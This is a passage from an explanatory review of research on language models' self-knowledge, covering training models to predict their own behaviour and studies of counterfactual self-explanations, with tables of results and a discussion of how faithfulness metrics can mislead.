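The same experiments can teach a model to predict its own behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about itself, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each example showed the model one of its own transcripts and asked whether a certain edit would change what it had done. Opus had investigated the small model, but the large one investigated itself, so the large model's improvement can't have come from a stronger investigator.

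Both models improved substantially on investigations held out from training, including transcripts from PETRI, an automated tool that puts models through risky scenarios. The training data contained no PETRI transcripts. Both models' AUC scores were within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, which read the same transcripts.

The training also contained no planted hints, but it helped the models predict whether removing a hint would change their answer. The percentages below are calculated from the published error rates. Half of the hints had changed the answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

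| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion on a personal dispute | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested answer to an MMLU question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion on a personal dispute | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, suggested answer to an MMLU question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The larger model's results were weak because it rarely answered yes. Even after training, it identified only 11% of the cases where a user's opinion had changed its answer, though it almost never reported a change that had not happened.

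Training the models to write complete explanations worked less well. When asked why it had judged a dispute as it did, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected its judgment and in 82% of those where it hadn't. Before training, both rates were 1%. The model had learned to cite the opinion whether or not it mattered. The larger model learned to distinguish the two kinds of case to some extent, with rates of 61% and 31%.

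On the held-out investigations, the untrained models' explanations did not help predictors. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The difference in tasks may explain why this result appears to contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A patient record has about ten features, so an explanation that names two or three of them has a good chance of including the one that changes. In a long conversation, almost anything could be the cause. CHIVE also keeps only behaviour that a strong model failed to predict, and in those cases the most obvious reason is more likely to be wrong.

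### Asking a model how to change its own answer

A model can also explain its answer by describing a change to the input that would change the answer. A doctor might ask what would make a patient low-risk, and the model might reply that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would be enough. The doctor can check this by giving the model the edited record in a new conversation. The edit is valid if the answer changes, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it.

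If the answer switches at 125, then "110" is true but a larger change than necessary, while "130" is false and would mislead the doctor about what the model responds to.

Finding the smallest edit is usually impractical, because there are too many possible inputs. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using tasks small enough to try every input. In one task, the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 from 80 possible ages and 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 combinations. For each record $z$, they could then find the nearest record with the opposite answer, $z^*$, and measure how far the model's own edit, $z'$, overshot it:

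$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

The distance $d$ averages the changes across all features, each as a share of that feature's range, so the largest possible distance is 1.

When the prompt didn't mention the size of the edit, the seven models' edits were valid 97% of the time on the income task, but they were often far too large. The edits from OpenAI's o3 were always valid on all three tasks, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to change a house so that its own predicted price would be above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, and readers can learn almost nothing from that edit about which feature mattered.

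When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, the share of valid edits on the income task fell to 36%. The valid edits were now small, but across all tasks the models found the smallest valid edit only 15% of the time. More capable models had no clear advantage.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler reasons for the failures. The reasoning models could nearly always identify the closest of four records, so they understood the measure of distance. Llama 3.3 70B's answers were also stable, since 91% of its invalid edits stayed invalid across 50 rewordings of the question. But in 30 reasoning texts from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. The model wrote about the classifier as though it were a different system. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

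### Why larger models seemed to do better

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on edits to ordinary text. On sentences from film reviews, 42% to 99% of the edits produced the intended answer, depending on the model. On school maths problems, the range was 0% to 13%.

In one maths problem, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26 when given it in a new conversation.

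This failure reflects poor arithmetic at least as much as poor self-knowledge, because a model good at maths could write a problem with the answer 25 without knowing anything about itself. Leaving the earlier conversation in view raised the share of successful maths edits to between 17% and 86%. The model had seen which answer it was supposed to reach and often gave it, so edits need to be checked in a new conversation.

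Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reported much better results for large models in September 2026. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to reverse their own labels with minimal edits to film reviews and e-SNLI sentence pairs. These are the shares of edits that changed the label, averaged over three prompts:

| Text | Llama, 1B → 70B | Qwen, 1.5B → 72B |
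| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 4.2% → 89.3% | 12.4% → 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 19.8% → 88.5% | 51.4% → 93.6% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made a larger share of their changes to words that people had marked as relevant to the label.

The two 2025 studies conflict less with this than they first seem to. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid edits more often, but in their table the 70-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 8-billion one on all six datasets. The smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, while much of the improvement in the 2026 study came below that size. With the basic prompt, Llama's success rate on film reviews rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, and then only to 82% at 70 billion.

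The studies also measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text an edit preserves, and they note that a smaller edit might still work. Their sample prompt contains a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience. The model's edited version calls the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising, which reverses the label, but a reader can't tell whether changing "dull" alone would have been enough. Mayne and colleagues also found high validity when they didn't ask for the smallest edit, but they could try every input and so showed that the edits were often far larger than necessary.

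Reversing a film review's sentiment requires little self-knowledge, since nearly any classifier will call a glowing review positive. The basic prompt in the 2026 study referred to "the classifier" without identifying it as the model itself. For house prices, general knowledge is enough to predict that larger houses cost more, but not to predict the size at which a particular model changes its answer.

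Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model which words had caused its label, then let it edit only those words. The edits usually overlapped more with the words people had marked. They conclude that this prompt made edits look more human but less faithful. Their table supports this for the three largest Qwen models, but the prompt had a higher success rate than the basic one in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The safer conclusion is that overlap with the words people marked is a poor guide to whether an edit will work.

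### Predicting the answer without learning the cause

An explanation can improve predictions even if it names the wrong cause. Suppose Spielberg's name drives a model's labels for film reviews, but its explanations always cite tone. In ordinary reviews, praise and famous directors tend to go together, so a predictor that follows the stated reason will often be right. The normalised gain could be positive even though every explanation masks the influence of Spielberg's name. On harsh reviews of Spielberg films, the same explanations would make the predictor less accurate.

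The edits therefore determine what the test can detect. In the 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues took their edits from real data. This keeps the edits realistic, but combinations of features that are rare in real life are also rare in the test. To find out whether an explanation names the cause of a prediction, researchers need enough cases where the stated reason and the most likely alternative would lead to different answers.

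A correct explanation can also score poorly. If a predictor can already guess from the review that the name matters, an explanation that correctly names Spielberg won't improve the predictor's accuracy. A gain of zero can therefore mean that the explanation was wrong, that it was right but obvious, or that it didn't cover the feature that the edit changed.
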